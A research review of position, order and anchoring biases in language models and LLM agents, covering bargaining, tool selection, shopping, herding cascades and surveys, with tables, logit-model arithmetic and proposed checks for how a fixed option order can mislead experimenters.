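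Kraishan found no evidence that reasoning models were less biased. Their average score, ignoring direction, was 0.031 higher than their counterparts', with a 95% interval from −0.010 to 0.074. Raising the limit on reasoning from 1,024 tokens to 4,096 and then 8,192 didn't reliably reduce bias either, but it also didn't add much reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 used an average of 437, 575 and 620 tokens at the three limits, and GPT-5.1 used about 117 at all three. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest limit. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of much longer reasoning, and evaluators should log the tokens a model uses instead of relying on the setting.

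In all seven models, anchoring shifted choices in the same direction as it does in people. The average score was +0.163, or about 1.6 options on an 11-option scale. Framing, loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment went the opposite way from people in every model, but with five scenarios for each bias, only the framing reversal was statistically reliable. The sixth bias, availability, was close to zero. As with the other biases, longer reasoning didn't reliably change anchoring.

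Kraishan suggests that training models to give rational-looking answers may have reversed some of the other biases. For example, a model that calculates expected values will look like the reverse of a loss-averse person. The same training may reduce anchoring less because an uncertain quantity often can't be calculated from the prompt, which leaves the irrelevant number as one of the few cues. The experiment didn't test either explanation.

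This could also be why reasoning seems to help more with position bias than with anchoring, as in Wadi and Ma's shopping sessions. Going back over a list can correct for its order, but it doesn't supply missing evidence about an unknown quantity.

Adding an instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring in all five scenarios, but the average reduction was only 0.015, about 9% of the effect, and wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.057).

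### Opening prices in bargaining

In a negotiation, the first number is usually an offer. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, had agents bargain over a camera. The seller opened at $550 or $520, or the buyer made the first offer. The average final prices for three older models as buyers were:

| Buyer | Seller opens at $550 | Seller opens at $520 | Buyer opens |
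|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $444.60 | $432.10 | $422.60 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470.20 | $455.40 | $434.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481.40 | $476.00 | $485.60 |

Lowering the opening price by $30 lowered the final price by $5 to $15. Making the first offer helped the two Pro models, but Flash paid the most when it opened, so these results don't support a general rule that buyers should go first.

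The buyers weren't necessarily making a mistake. An asking price is evidence about what the seller would accept, so a buyer that doesn't know the seller's costs should give it some weight. The final price also depends on the seller's concessions, which start from the asking price. To isolate an error, the evaluator could tell the buyer that the asking price was chosen at random, then check whether its first counteroffer is the same at $550 as at $520, as it should be.

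Correlations between opening and final offers are much weaker evidence of anchoring, because something else may determine both. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had agents negotiate the quantity and payment in a supply contract. Only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. When the buyer made the first offer, the quantity it proposed had a correlation of 0.91 with the final quantity, but the correlation was only 0.35 among buyers with high demand and 0.31 among those with low demand. Most of the overall correlation arose because buyers with high demand both asked for more and got more, as they should in sensible bargaining.

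For payments, the correlation stayed between 0.63 and 0.69 within each type of buyer. Anchoring could explain this, but the data pool nine models, and models that open with low payments may also bargain harder later.

Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, reported correlations of 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro between the seller's opening price and the final price, and concluded that anchoring persists in advanced models. But they first rescaled both prices to run from the seller's valuation (0) to the buyer's (1), which can create a correlation by itself. Suppose every game opens at 50 and ends at 48. The rescaled prices are 0.75 and 0.70 if the seller's valuation is 20 and the buyer's is 60, but 0.25 and 0.20 if the valuations are 40 and 80. The rescaled prices rise and fall together even though the opening price never changed. This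 is a real concern here because many of the openings were at 50. Oh and colleagues' experiment avoids the problem by setting the opening price directly.

### The side that moves second in a market

*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) studies first offers in a double auction, where buyers post bids and sellers post asking prices until a bid meets an asking price. Each of the 11 buyers had a maximum price it could pay, and each of the 11 sellers had a minimum it could accept. The researchers ran the market ten times with each of three models.

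The first offers from whichever side moved first varied widely. Those from the other side were much more tightly clustered, and Struski and colleagues describe them as anchored on the opening offer. In the GPT-5.4 markets, all but one of the agents making the second side's first offer offered exactly their own limit, which would leave them no profit if accepted. The exception came after the opening offer had already led to a trade. The pattern partly reversed for GPT-5.4 mini, with some first movers offering their limit and second movers trying for a profit.

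This looks more like an error than a sensible use of information. The agents could have asked for a better price and revised it later, and an opening offer gave them no reason to give up their whole profit. But it may not be anchoring in the strict sense. An agent that goes straight to its own limit is reacting to the fact that an offer was made, and its price may not depend on the amount offered. An evaluator could test this by setting the first asking price at $2.50 in some runs and $3.00 in others, then checking whether the same buyer's bid changes.

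The agents in Magentic Marketplace took the first proposal to arrive. This can happen even when every proposal has the same price, so it doesn't require an anchor.

### An agent's own earlier estimate

Agents often write an estimate and act on it several steps later. There is very little direct evidence on whether that estimate works as an anchor.

*Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closest, but it measured confidence instead of actions. Over five turns, Claude Sonnet 4.6 became less confident, mainly on open-ended questions, where its stated confidence fell from about 87% to 78%. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no clear change. In Li and Ding's test, a model's earlier verdicts affected its next one, but each verdict was about a different proposal. In one of Oh and colleagues' transcripts, a GPT-4o mini buyer may even have been too little attached to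 its earlier figures. It offered $480, went down to $475 and $450, then returned to $480 and accepted.

A direct test could work as follows:

1. The agent estimates the value of an item, and the evaluator saves the context.
2. The evaluator makes three copies: one with the estimate raised by 30%, one with it lowered by 30%, and one with it removed. Any reasoning that supports the original figure has to come out of all three.
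3. Each copy then receives the same new evidence, such as recent sale prices for identical items.
4. The agent makes a bid in each copy, and the evaluator compares the bids over many items.

The third step matters because an agent should normally act on its own estimate, so a higher bid after a higher estimate isn't a bias in itself. Once sale prices have established what the item is worth, the old estimate should no longer affect the bid. If the bid still varies with the old estimate, the agent has anchored on its own number.

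## Whether actions are more exposed than answers

Moving the correct option usually changes a large model's accuracy on exam questions by only a few percentage points. Agents choosing tools in BiasBusters, products in ACES or proposals in Magentic Marketplace showed order effects of tens of percentage points. These agents also chose between more closely matched options, so the larger effects may not mean that acting makes a model more sensitive to order.

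Order effects could be larger when a model acts than when it answers, an effect of the same size could do more harm when it changes an action than an answer, or both.

### Close choices and clear choices

The logit model that measures order effects can also predict when they will be large. With two options, it gives

*P*(first) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*g* + *b*)),

where *g* is how much better the model rates the first option than the second, and *b* is the advantage of coming first. The table uses *b* = 1.

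| Quality gap | Better option's share when first | Better option's share when second | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal options) | 73% | 27% | 46 points |
| 1 | 88% | 50% | 38 points |
| 2 | 95% | 73% | 22 points |
| 4 | 99% | 95% | 4 points |

The same bias produces a 46-point effect between equal options and a 4-point effect when one option is clearly better. The formula is the same for answers and actions, so if actions are more exposed to order effects, either acting increases the bias *b* or agents more often face choices between similarly good options.

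In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) had GPT-5.4 nano call one of two tools, with every pair shown in both orders. When the listings were identical, the model called the first-listed tool more often than the second by 72 percentage points. The gap was 47 points when the listings were worded differently but equivalent, and zero when only one tool covered the region or language in the request. The model called a tool in all three cases, so taking an action isn't enough to produce an order effect.

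The shopping agents tested by Cherep and colleagues show a similar pattern. Each agent had two product pages open in separate tabs and put one product in the cart. The median effect of seeing a product first, whether it helped or hurt that product, was 10 points for ordinary pairs and 27 points for pairs with the same rating and price. The effect grew for 14 of the 17 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, where it rose from 2 points to 47. It shrank for GPT-5, o3 and Llama 4 Scout. The matched pairs used different products from the ordinary pairs, so closeness may not explain the whole change. Human shoppers saw only the ordinary pairs, where the effect was 4 points and not statistically significant, so their result can't show whether agents are more biased than people in close choices.

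Order matters little in clear-cut answers too. In *Maya a1* (2026), Gemma 4 31B sorted short texts into three or five categories under every rotation of the category list. Its answer changed for 0.9% of 106 sentiment items, 2.4% of 82 hardware items and none of 58 support tickets. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) varied the time horizon in choices between short-term and long-term options. Across 30 models, order bias was concentrated at certain horizons and small elsewhere, although the question's form stayed the same.

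### When the position advantage changes

In *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino (2025) tested five models on pairs of answers, putting the better answer first and then second. The easiest set had Italian questions with a passage that contained the answer. A harder version left out the passage. One further set used human judgments of which of two long answers was better, and another used human judgments of which of two similar online arguments had changed someone's mind. The table shows Gemini 1.5's accuracy in each order. The last column gives the value of *b* calculated from the formula, treating all the questions in a set as if they had the same quality gap.

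| Choice | Better answer first | Better answer second | Implied *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question with passage | 93.0% | 90.9% | 0.1 |
| Question without passage | 76.5% | 61.2% | 0.4 |
| Better long answer | 79.1% | 49.0% | 0.7 |
| More persuasive argument | 32.1% | 80.8% | −1.1 |

Order mattered much more in the uncertain choices, as the simple model predicts. But the last column varies, and it would be constant if the position advantage were fixed. Pooling may explain some of the rise from 0.1 to 0.7, because questions on which the model is firmly right or wrong hide the effect of order on the others, but it can't explain the change of sign. All five models did better on the arguments when the more persuasive one came second. Labruna and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned this from online debates, in which a stronger argument often answers a weaker one.

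Order effects in tool calls can also reverse. When Wang added praise to a tool whose numerical limit was too small for the task, such as a 5 MB limit for a 300 MB file, GPT-5.4 nano went from preferring the first tool by 72 points to preferring the second by 71. In the simple model, a larger quality gap can shrink an order effect but can't reverse it. The direction of the effect also varies between models. In an exploratory test with two neutral listings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called the first tool in 21% of trials, while the OpenAI models and DeepSeek-V3 called it in at least 80%.

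Even small changes to a prompt can alter the position advantage. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) gave Gemma 4 two conflicting texts and measured effects in log-odds, the scale used for *g* and *b*. Position shifted the answer by 0.265, enough to turn an even choice into a 57-43 split. The prompt's description of the sources shifted it by 1.054, enough to turn an even choice into a 74-26 split. The position effect varied at least fivefold with the wording of the headers and the amount of text the two sources shared.

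List length also complicates the comparison between actions and answers. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that models' predictions concentrated more on early options as the number of options grew, even when the options were numbered in reverse. An agent often gets more search results or tools than an exam question has options. If a 20-tool test shows a stronger order effect than a four-option exam, the cause could therefore be the longer list rather than the fact that the model is acting.

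### Tie-breaking and distorted judgment

An agent that takes the first of two equally good tools is breaking a tie. If it would otherwise prefer the second tool but takes the first, the order has distorted its judgment. *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) introduced a way to distinguish these cases.

Researchers asked three older models, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, to choose the strongest job candidate or the best wall colour for a child's room. They sorted the candidates and colours into four tiers of quality, and the models compared options within a tier. With two options, all three models favoured the first in the highest tier and the second in the lowest, but they switched at different tiers. For résumés, Llama favoured the first option in the top two tiers, and GPT-4o mini only in the top one. With three options, GPT-4o mini sometimes favoured the one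 in the middle position. At the least random setting, it always chose the middle option when comparing colours from the second-lowest tier.

The simple model doesn't predict this shift. It includes only the difference in quality between options, so it gives the same order effect for two excellent candidates as for two weak ones. Yin and colleagues suggest that a language model compares each option with a reference point learned in training, so that a good first option gets a boost and a poor one a penalty. They didn't test this explanation, and they acknowledge that it doesn't obviously account for the preference for the middle.

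Their method relies on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a language model picks its next token. At temperature 0, the language model almost always gives its most likely answer, so in the simple model it picks the first option whenever *g* + *b* is above zero. If *b* is 1, an option that is better by 0.5 always wins when it comes first and loses when it comes second. It therefore wins half of the runs over both orders, as it would if the two options were equally good. At temperature 1, the same option wins 82% of runs when first and 38% when second. Its average of 60% shows a preference that the results at temperature 0 did not.

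Yin and colleagues therefore sort preferences into three kinds:

| Kind of preference | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1, both orders averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | Same option in both orders | Same option favoured |
| Fragile | Order decides | One option favoured |
| Indifferent | Order decides | Even split |

When models chose between two colours at temperature 0, order decided at least 98% of choices in all 12 combinations of model and tier. At temperature 1, eight of the 12 combinations showed a statistically significant preference for one colour. Order had therefore overridden a preference in most combinations at temperature 0, although many of the preferences may have been slight. In one résumé comparison, a model chose one candidate 1.5 times as often as the other.

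These results show that distortion happens, but not how often. Yin and colleagues selected pairs in which neither option won consistently, which excluded most robust preferences. The method also identifies the option the model prefers, which may not be the better one. Claude 3 Haiku chose "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 64% of 128 comparisons, regardless of their résumés. Yin and colleagues think that such name preferences explain why position bias was weaker for résumés than for colours in two of the models. In the formula, an irrelevant preference has the same effect as a quality gap, so it makes choices more stable without making them better.

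Yin and colleagues also propose treating a strong preference for the first option as a sign that both options are good. This is risky because the results for online arguments show that the kind of text can also change whether a model prefers the first or second option.

### Large effects without an action

Some of the largest order effects in recent models come from tests in which the model only gives an opinion. In Lech Mazur's LLM Position Bias Benchmark (2026), models compare two lightly edited versions of the same story, then compare them again in the opposite order, and can decline to choose. In the first results, from April 2026, the median model changed its pick in 45% of the pairs it decided. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, at 66%.

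Noise alone could explain the median rate, but not GPT-5.4's, which is well above 50%. The models also picked the first story 63% of the time on average, which random choice wouldn't produce. Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro had the lowest rate, 20%, but it gave usable verdicts for only 55% of the pairs, and its rate may be low partly because it declined to judge the closest ones.

*The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) asked models which of two attributes a future update should improve, and to answer with a single letter. Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B picked a different winner in nearly half of decisive pairs when the order of the attributes changed. GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemma 4 31B were almost unaffected. They may have had a smaller position bias or stronger preferences between the attributes, and the flip rate doesn't show which.

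The product recommendations collected by Buecheler and colleagues were also answers, since the model only had to write "Left" or "Right". GPT-4o chose the first product in 56% of trials overall, but in about 65% when the sales claim on one product had little influence. Order effects can therefore be large when the choice is close, whether or not the model acts.

### The missing comparison

Models' answers can be a poor guide to their actions. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found only limited agreement between the values ten models endorsed in a questionnaire and those they expressed when choosing what to do in a scenario. The study didn't test order effects.

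*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* has the closest comparison for order effects. Ten models answered questions about invented facts, such as who directed a fictional symposium in 2003. In the active version, the agent could make three tool calls to search and open documents. The first results page always had one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one irrelevant document. The researchers swapped the first two. In the passive version, the prompt contained the full text of five relevant documents, with either a right or a wrong one first.

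In the active version, putting the wrong document first increased wrong answers by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. The increase was 26 points for Claude Opus 5 and 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 9.6-point increase for Claude Fable 5 is less certain, because missing responses could have reversed it. In the passive version, the study detected an effect only in Qwen3-Next, where it was 7.5 points.

This result is weaker evidence that acting increases order effects than it first appears, because the two versions also differed in the evidence available. The five documents in the passive version favoured the right answer by three to two. An agent that searched once and opened both relevant documents had used all three calls and had one document for each answer, so it had no majority to follow. The simple model therefore predicts a larger order effect in the active version even if acting itself makes no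 difference. The researchers likewise say that the comparison concerns the whole process of getting evidence, not any single part of it.

When the wrong document comes first, an agent may answer without opening the right one, which can't happen to a model that already has all the evidence. In the study's trials with this order, Claude Opus 5 gave the wrong answer in none of the 58 trials in which it opened the right document and in 43% of the 142 in which it didn't. Opus 5 chose which documents to open, so this doesn't prove that opening the right one prevented the error, but it fits that explanation. MiniMax M2.5, however, gave the wrong answer in 66% of trials even after opening the right document.

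A search for an experiment that held the material fixed and varied only answering versus acting found none. Such an experiment could start from saved contexts in which an agent is about to choose a tool or record:

1. The evaluator makes two copies of each context, with the same tool list, history and options. One ends with an instruction to name the best option, and the other with an instruction to call it.
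2. Each copy runs with the options in both orders, at the same reasoning effort. The named option and the call use the same identifier, so that the answer format doesn't favour a letter.
3. The contexts include equal options, slightly different ones and clearly different ones. Repeated runs in the same order measure the noise.
4. The evaluator calculates the order effect for answers and for calls at each level of difference, then compares the two.

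Detecting a 10-point difference between the two order effects would take about 784 independent runs in each of the four combinations of instruction and order. Using the same contexts in all four could reduce this number. A further condition could add a warning that the call can't be undone, which might make the model compare the options more carefully. If answers and calls showed the same order effects, the large effects in agent tests would have to come from closer choices, longer lists or missing evidence.

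### When the same bias does more harm

The same order bias can do more harm when a model acts than when it only answers, because there may be no one to catch a mistake before it takes effect. Suppose order effects lead a model to choose the wrong customer record in 4 of every 100 requests. If the model only recommends a record and the user catches nine errors in ten, an average of 0.4 mistakes per 100 requests remain. If an agent edits the record immediately, all four take effect. The agent may be able to restore an address it changed by mistake, but it can't take back personal details it sent to the wrong person.

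Order can also change what an agent learns. When an agent opens the first search result and stops, it never compares that result with the others. The risk of error also grows with each choice. If order causes an error in 2% of choices and the errors are independent, an agent that makes ten choices has an 18% chance of making at least one error. The chance of failing the task may be lower, because the agent may notice an error and correct it.

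The harm also depends on who sets the order. If the order is random, a position bias helps the better option about as often as it hurts it. A seller or platform that sets the order can make the bias favor the same option every time. The next table shows how often the agent picks the worse of two options in the simple model with *b* = 1.

| Quality gap | No position bias | Position bias, random order | Position bias, worse option always first |
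|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 31% | 50% |
| 2 | 12% | 16% | 27% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 2.7% | 4.7% |

With a gap of 1, the bias adds 4 points to the error rate when the order is random and 23 points when the worse option always comes first. Buecheler and colleagues describe product order as a channel the platform controls, and the price premiums they measured suggest the first position could be worth money to a seller. A seller can also influence the choice without controlling the order. In Wang's test, GPT-5.4 nano chose a heavily praised tool in the second position 98% of the time.

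A bias matters more when many users rely on the same model. Human shoppers have different habits, so some of their biases cancel out. If every user's agent has *b* = 1 and sees two equally good suppliers in the same order, the first supplier gets 73% of the sales. No user is worse off on that purchase, but the second supplier loses business for a reason unrelated to its service.

Early choices can change the order that later agents see. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, tested this with 13 models and 48 new songs, which the agents judged by title and lyrics. Each agent chose four songs from the list and decided which to recommend. In one condition, agents saw how many recommendations each song had, with the titles in random order. In another, the list also put the most recommended songs first. For each model, eight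 separate populations of 720 agents went through each condition.

Sorting the list by recommendations moved the results further from the agents' independent judgments in 12 of the 13 models. In all 13 models, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to independent agents did. On average, the results diverged from independent judgment about four times as much as in a similar experiment with people, though that experiment used different songs and counted downloads. More capable models were less affected.

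The effect of sorting reflects more than position bias, because the prompt told agents that the list was in order of recommendations. Following a popular choice can be sensible when the earlier choices were independent. Here, many of the earlier agents had followed the list, so the ranking contained less information than it would have if they had chosen independently.

### Why the harm may be smaller

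Order effects are most visible when the options are equal, but a random pick between equal options does not harm the user. In the simple model with random orders, the bias raises the chance of picking the worse option by about 4 percentage points when the gap between the options is 1 or 2, and by 0.9 points when it is 4. Multiplying each increase by the gap gives average losses of 0.04, 0.08 and 0.04, so the user loses most when the options differ moderately.

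This only holds if the options are equal for the user as well as for the model. The records of two customers with the same name are not equal for the user, even if they are for the model. An evaluator therefore needs to know how much each choice would harm the user, as well as how often order changes the choice.

Agents can also correct themselves by searching further. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* tested this by starting nine models with a record of ten unproductive searches. MiniMax M2.5 always found a more productive line of search, and seven other models did so in 83 to 96% of trials. Qwen3-Next did so in only 23.5%, compared with 87% after ten neutral searches. The unproductive searches still made eight of the nine models less likely to change direction.

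The models recovered less often when they ran the unproductive searches themselves. In an exploratory test, the search tool's first five results pages steered the agent towards a dead end, and then the tool worked normally. Claude Opus 5 continued past those pages in 99.5% of trials and changed direction in 85%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 continued past them in only 21.5%, though it usually changed direction when it did. In the other trials, it stopped before seeing any results that would make it reconsider.

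Reading more opposing evidence doesn't always improve accuracy. In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer, and an added instruction told the agent to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis. With the instruction, the share of trials in which GPT-5.6 Sol opened opposing documents rose by 39.5 percentage points, and its accuracy rose by 40 points. For MiniMax M2.5, that share rose by 7 points, but accuracy fell by 10.5 points.

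## How a fixed order leads to a false conclusion

When every run of an experiment uses the same order, researchers can mistake an effect of that order for an effect of what they meant to test. To catch this mistake, a reviewer has to identify the order that could explain the result, find a way to check whether it does, and work out how much of the claim still holds.

### A plan that seems to have no effect

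Developers often give an agent a written plan, and they can test whether the plan matters by removing it. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) tested programming agents with and without a standard four-step plan for fixing bugs. Without the plan, the agents fixed fewer bugs and fell back on routines learned in training, which partly overlapped with the plan. If the overlap had been complete, removing the plan would have changed nothing, even for an agent that followed every plan it received.

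In *The Default Trap*, Li and colleagues showed that the order of a list can create this kind of overlap. Their agents handled simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. In each task, the agent could usefully open either of two records first. Record A was originally listed first among the customer's orders or reservations, and record B was listed last. The agent received a plan that put A first, the same plan with B first, or no plan. A run normally ended when the agent opened one of the records. Li and colleagues tested 40 tasks under all three plan conditions, with the account list in its original order and reversed. They ran each combination three times on each of three models, for 2,160 runs.

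The table shows how often GPT-5.6 Luna opened record A in the shop tasks.

| Account list | A-first plan | No plan | B-first plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order (A at the top) | 100% | 96.7% | 0% |
| Reversed (A at the bottom) | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A researcher who used only the original order and compared the A-first plan with no plan would have found a difference of 3.3 points, or two runs out of 60. They would naturally have concluded that the plan was useless. With the list reversed, the same comparison gives a difference of 100 points.

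An identity connects these numbers. In terms of the share of runs that open A,

plan-switch effect = (A-first plan − no plan) + (no plan − B-first plan).

The identity is 100 = 3.3 + 96.7 in the original order and 100 = 100 + 0 in the reversed order. It holds for any three numbers, because it adds the no-plan share and subtracts it again. It shows that the no-plan share determines how the total divides between the two comparisons. The evidence about agents comes only from the experiment, in which reversing the list moved the no-plan share from one extreme to the other.

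The first comparison also had a ceiling. The agent already opened A in 96.7% of runs, so the A-first plan could raise that rate by at most 3.3 points, and it raised it by the full amount.

The other models followed the same pattern. In the shop tasks, reversing the list raised the measured effect of the A-first plan from 31.7 to 95.0 points for GPT-5.4 mini and from 15.0 to 96.7 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Across all six combinations of model and task type, reversing the list lowered the no-plan share by 63.3 to 98.3 points, while switching plans moved choices by 96.7 to 100 points in either order. The drops in the no-plan share are too large to be noise, since the lowest of the six 95% intervals starts at 44.4 points.

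The corrected claim is that the plan controls which record these agents open first, and that the effect of adding it depends on what they would have done without it. In a separate set of complete shop tasks, however, Luna succeeded in 80.0% of episodes without a plan, 77.8% with the A-first plan and 75.6% with the B-first plan. None of the shop or airline results showed a clear benefit or harm from the plan. The researcher might therefore be right that the plan doesn't improve results, but the 3.3-point difference isn't evidence of that.

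Removing a plan can affect whether the model chooses just one of two records, as well as which one it chooses. In an earlier and larger set of airline tasks, the B-first plan raised the share of runs in which GPT-5.4 mini opened B by 92 percentage points. About 23 of those points came from runs in which the model would otherwise not have chosen just one of the two records.

### Why the same order in both conditions isn't enough

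Order can explain a difference between two conditions even if both used the same order, unless the position bias adds the same number of percentage points to both. It can't do that near 0% or 100%. The table uses the logit model with an instruction that always adds 2 to the log-odds of opening A. Putting A at the top of the list adds 3, and putting it at the bottom subtracts 3.

| Place of A | Without instruction | With instruction | Measured effect |
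|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 95% | 99% | 4 points |
| No position effect | 50% | 88% | 38 points |
| Bottom | 5% | 27% | 22 points |

The instruction is equally strong in all three rows, but a researcher would report a very different effect depending on the list.

The quickest check is to reverse the list in the no-plan condition only. For one model and the 20 shop tasks, that takes 60 short runs. If the list can't be changed, the researcher can test a plan with the opposite priority. This would have revealed Luna's 100-point response in either order. Liu and colleagues included such a condition, in which the plan told the agent to write the fix before reproducing the bug. Reversing a list would have been less useful there, because the agents' default came from training.

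### Popular songs at the top of the list

Hashemi and colleagues concluded that language model agents tend to follow the crowd, generally more than people do. When the list put the most recommended songs first, an agent that follows the crowd and an agent that favours the top of any list would choose the same songs. Researchers can distinguish the two only in the other two conditions, because there each agent saw the 48 titles in its own random order.

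| Condition | Recommendation counts | Order of titles |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Hidden | Random for each agent |
| Weak influence | Shown | Random for each agent |
| Strong influence | Shown | Most recommended first |

Under weak influence, the songs at the top differ from one agent to the next, so a preference for early places can't consistently favour any song. Recommendations still moved away from the agents' independent judgments in all 13 models. In 12 of them, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than its independent appeal did. The central claim therefore doesn't depend on the sorted list.

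Sorting the list also increased the average divergence from independent judgment by 65%, excluding Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only model that didn't diverge further. Order could partly explain this increase. To see how much position might contribute, Hashemi and colleagues counted how often agents in the independent condition selected each of the 48 positions, a check that needs no new runs. Most models spread their selections about evenly, but Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini modestly favoured early positions.

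Position bias could still have been stronger in the sorted condition, for example if showing the counts made agents pay more attention to the top of the list. The weak-influence condition is evidence against this, because it also showed the counts and most models still selected the places about evenly. But only the sorted condition's prompt described the order, and an agent given that description might pick from the top without using the counts.

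The results for individual models suggest that sorting can affect the outcome even when a model doesn't generally favour early places. When the list was sorted, the correlation between a song's popularity and its independent appeal fell from 0.31 to 0.12 for Gemma 3 4B and from 0.35 to 0.15 for GPT-4o mini. It also fell from 0.37 to 0.15 for Qwen3-Next 80B, although that model didn't noticeably favour early places in randomly ordered lists.

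Hashemi and colleagues propose a direct test that puts the least recommended songs first. Position bias would then help unpopular songs, while crowd-following would still help the popular ones at the bottom. The prompt would have to describe the new order correctly.

Position bias also affects the comparison with people, whose data come from an earlier experiment. People strongly favoured items early in the list even when the order was random, so part of their apparent crowd-following in the sorted list may have been position bias. If so, the comparison understates how much more the models follow the crowd than people do.

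The study supports the claims that agents respond to visible recommendation counts and that sorting by those counts usually strengthens the effect. It does not show that crowd-following accounts for all of the increase. Even a small position bias could matter in such a system, because a song that gains a few early recommendations from its place in the list can then attract more.

### An early warning from comparison prompts

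In *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, Brucks and Toubia (2025) asked older models whether set B or set C was closer to set A. Each set held five items, such as countries. The researchers drew the sets at random, so neither B nor C should have been closer more often. But when the prompt listed the sets as A, B, C and asked which was closer, a 2023 version of GPT-4 chose B in 91.67% of cases. A recruiter who compared candidates this way and always listed a favourite as B could have mistaken the model's choice for independent support for that candidate.

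To find the cause, Brucks and Toubia wrote 32 versions of each prompt, varying the order of the sets, the order of the labels, the type of label (letters or symbols), the question (closer or farther) and whether GPT-4 had to explain its answer. Across all versions, GPT-4 chose the first option 63.21% of the time. With letters, it chose B over C 74.27% of the time but the first option only 53.55% of the time, so the letter mattered more than the position. With symbols, it chose the first option 73.35% of the time.

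Changing the question provides a check without reordering the options. GPT-4 chose the first option in 70.36% of prompts that asked which set was closer and 56.37% of those that asked which was farther. A consistent model's shares would add up to 100%, but these add up to about 127%. GPT-4 therefore picked the first set as both the closer and the farther one in at least about 27% of matched prompts.

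Telling a model that the order is random does not replace checking for order effects. In a second study, which used 64,800 prompts and single words instead of sets, GPT-4 chose the first option 63.82% of the time when told that the order and labels were random, and 65.00% of the time when told that the researchers had chosen them. Either statement reversed Llama 3.1's bias, making it favour the second option.

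Brucks and Toubia recommend taking the majority answer over all versions of a prompt. They report that this eliminated the bias, since GPT-4 then picked each of the two sets about equally often (50.01%). This is weaker evidence than it appears. With 180 groups of sets, the share of majority answers would be either exactly 50% or at least a quarter of a percentage point away from it, so 50.01% is probably an average over individual answers. In a balanced design, that average would be near 50% even for a model that always chose the first option. A separate test with single words is more informative because the majority answer was also more accurate there.

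Columbia Business School's press release about this research, *No Matter the Question, ChatGPT wants to be First* (2025), overstates the result by describing an overwhelming preference for the first option regardless of how the prompt is written. The paper shows that the preference was slight with letters and strong with symbols, and that it could reverse in Llama 3.1. Even so, one prompt can't show which option these models considered closer.

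### Signs of an order effect in a published result

A reviewer can often spot a possible order effect from the methods and the main table, then test it cheaply:

| Sign | Cheapest check |
|---|---|
| The condition without the treatment is near 0% or 100% | Reverse the list in that condition only |
| The list was sorted by the quality under study, such as popularity or price | Shuffle the list and keep that information visible |
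| The answers look similar on questions that should have very different answers | Count the letters or places in the saved answers |
| The groups under comparison differ by only a few points | Reverse the options for half of the sample |
| A balanced average is close to 50% | Count how often the model gives the same letter in both orders, as Won and colleagues did |
| The researchers tested for position bias on different material | Repeat the test on the material in the study |

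In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 questions from a US census survey. People divide almost evenly when asked their sex, while most answer "no" when asked whether they gave birth in the past year. Untuned models, however, spread their answers over the options to a similar degree on both questions. All the models chose the option labelled A too often or too rarely, and this bias was especially strong in models with up to a few billion parameters. Depending on which answer to the question about sex came first, GPT-2 could appear to represent a mostly female population or a mostly male one.

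When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged the answers over different orders, the untuned models' answers became almost evenly spread on every question. Most of the apparent differences between these models disappeared. Correcting for order therefore doesn't always uncover a hidden preference, because the model may have little preference.

The order of options can also distort small differences between groups. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) had a model answer survey questions as a liberal or a conservative and converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1. With the options in their original order, the liberal average was 0.48 and the conservative average 0.44. With the options reversed, they were 0.26 and 0.27. Reversal moved the averages by about 0.2, several times the gap between the groups, and changed which group scored higher. An average over many questions can hide real differences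 on individual ones, but a researcher who saw only the first pair of averages might have wrongly concluded that the gap between them was meaningful. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) similarly found that superficial changes, such as reversing an answer scale, often had larger effects than real differences between human cultures.

A test that finds no order effect on one kind of material doesn't rule one out on another. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) describes model judges that always declared a tie between two identical plain texts, in either order. The same judges were sensitive to order when only one of the texts displayed citations. The direction of a known bias can also change with the material. According to its developer, Jev leans towards the first option, but in one of the two studies in *JEV versus LLMs* it leaned towards the second. Correcting that study's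 results for the documented bias would have made them worse.

### When a fixed order is harmless

A fixed order does no harm when the options differ so much that order can't change the choice. Wang found that order mattered most when the tool listings gave an agent no reason to prefer either tool. Order still had a large effect when one tool came with praise but couldn't do the job, so a difference between the listings isn't always enough. A fixed order also does little harm when the treatment overrides it in both directions. In *The Default Trap*, comparing the A-first and B-first plans gave the same result with either list, even though the comparisons with no plan changed completely.

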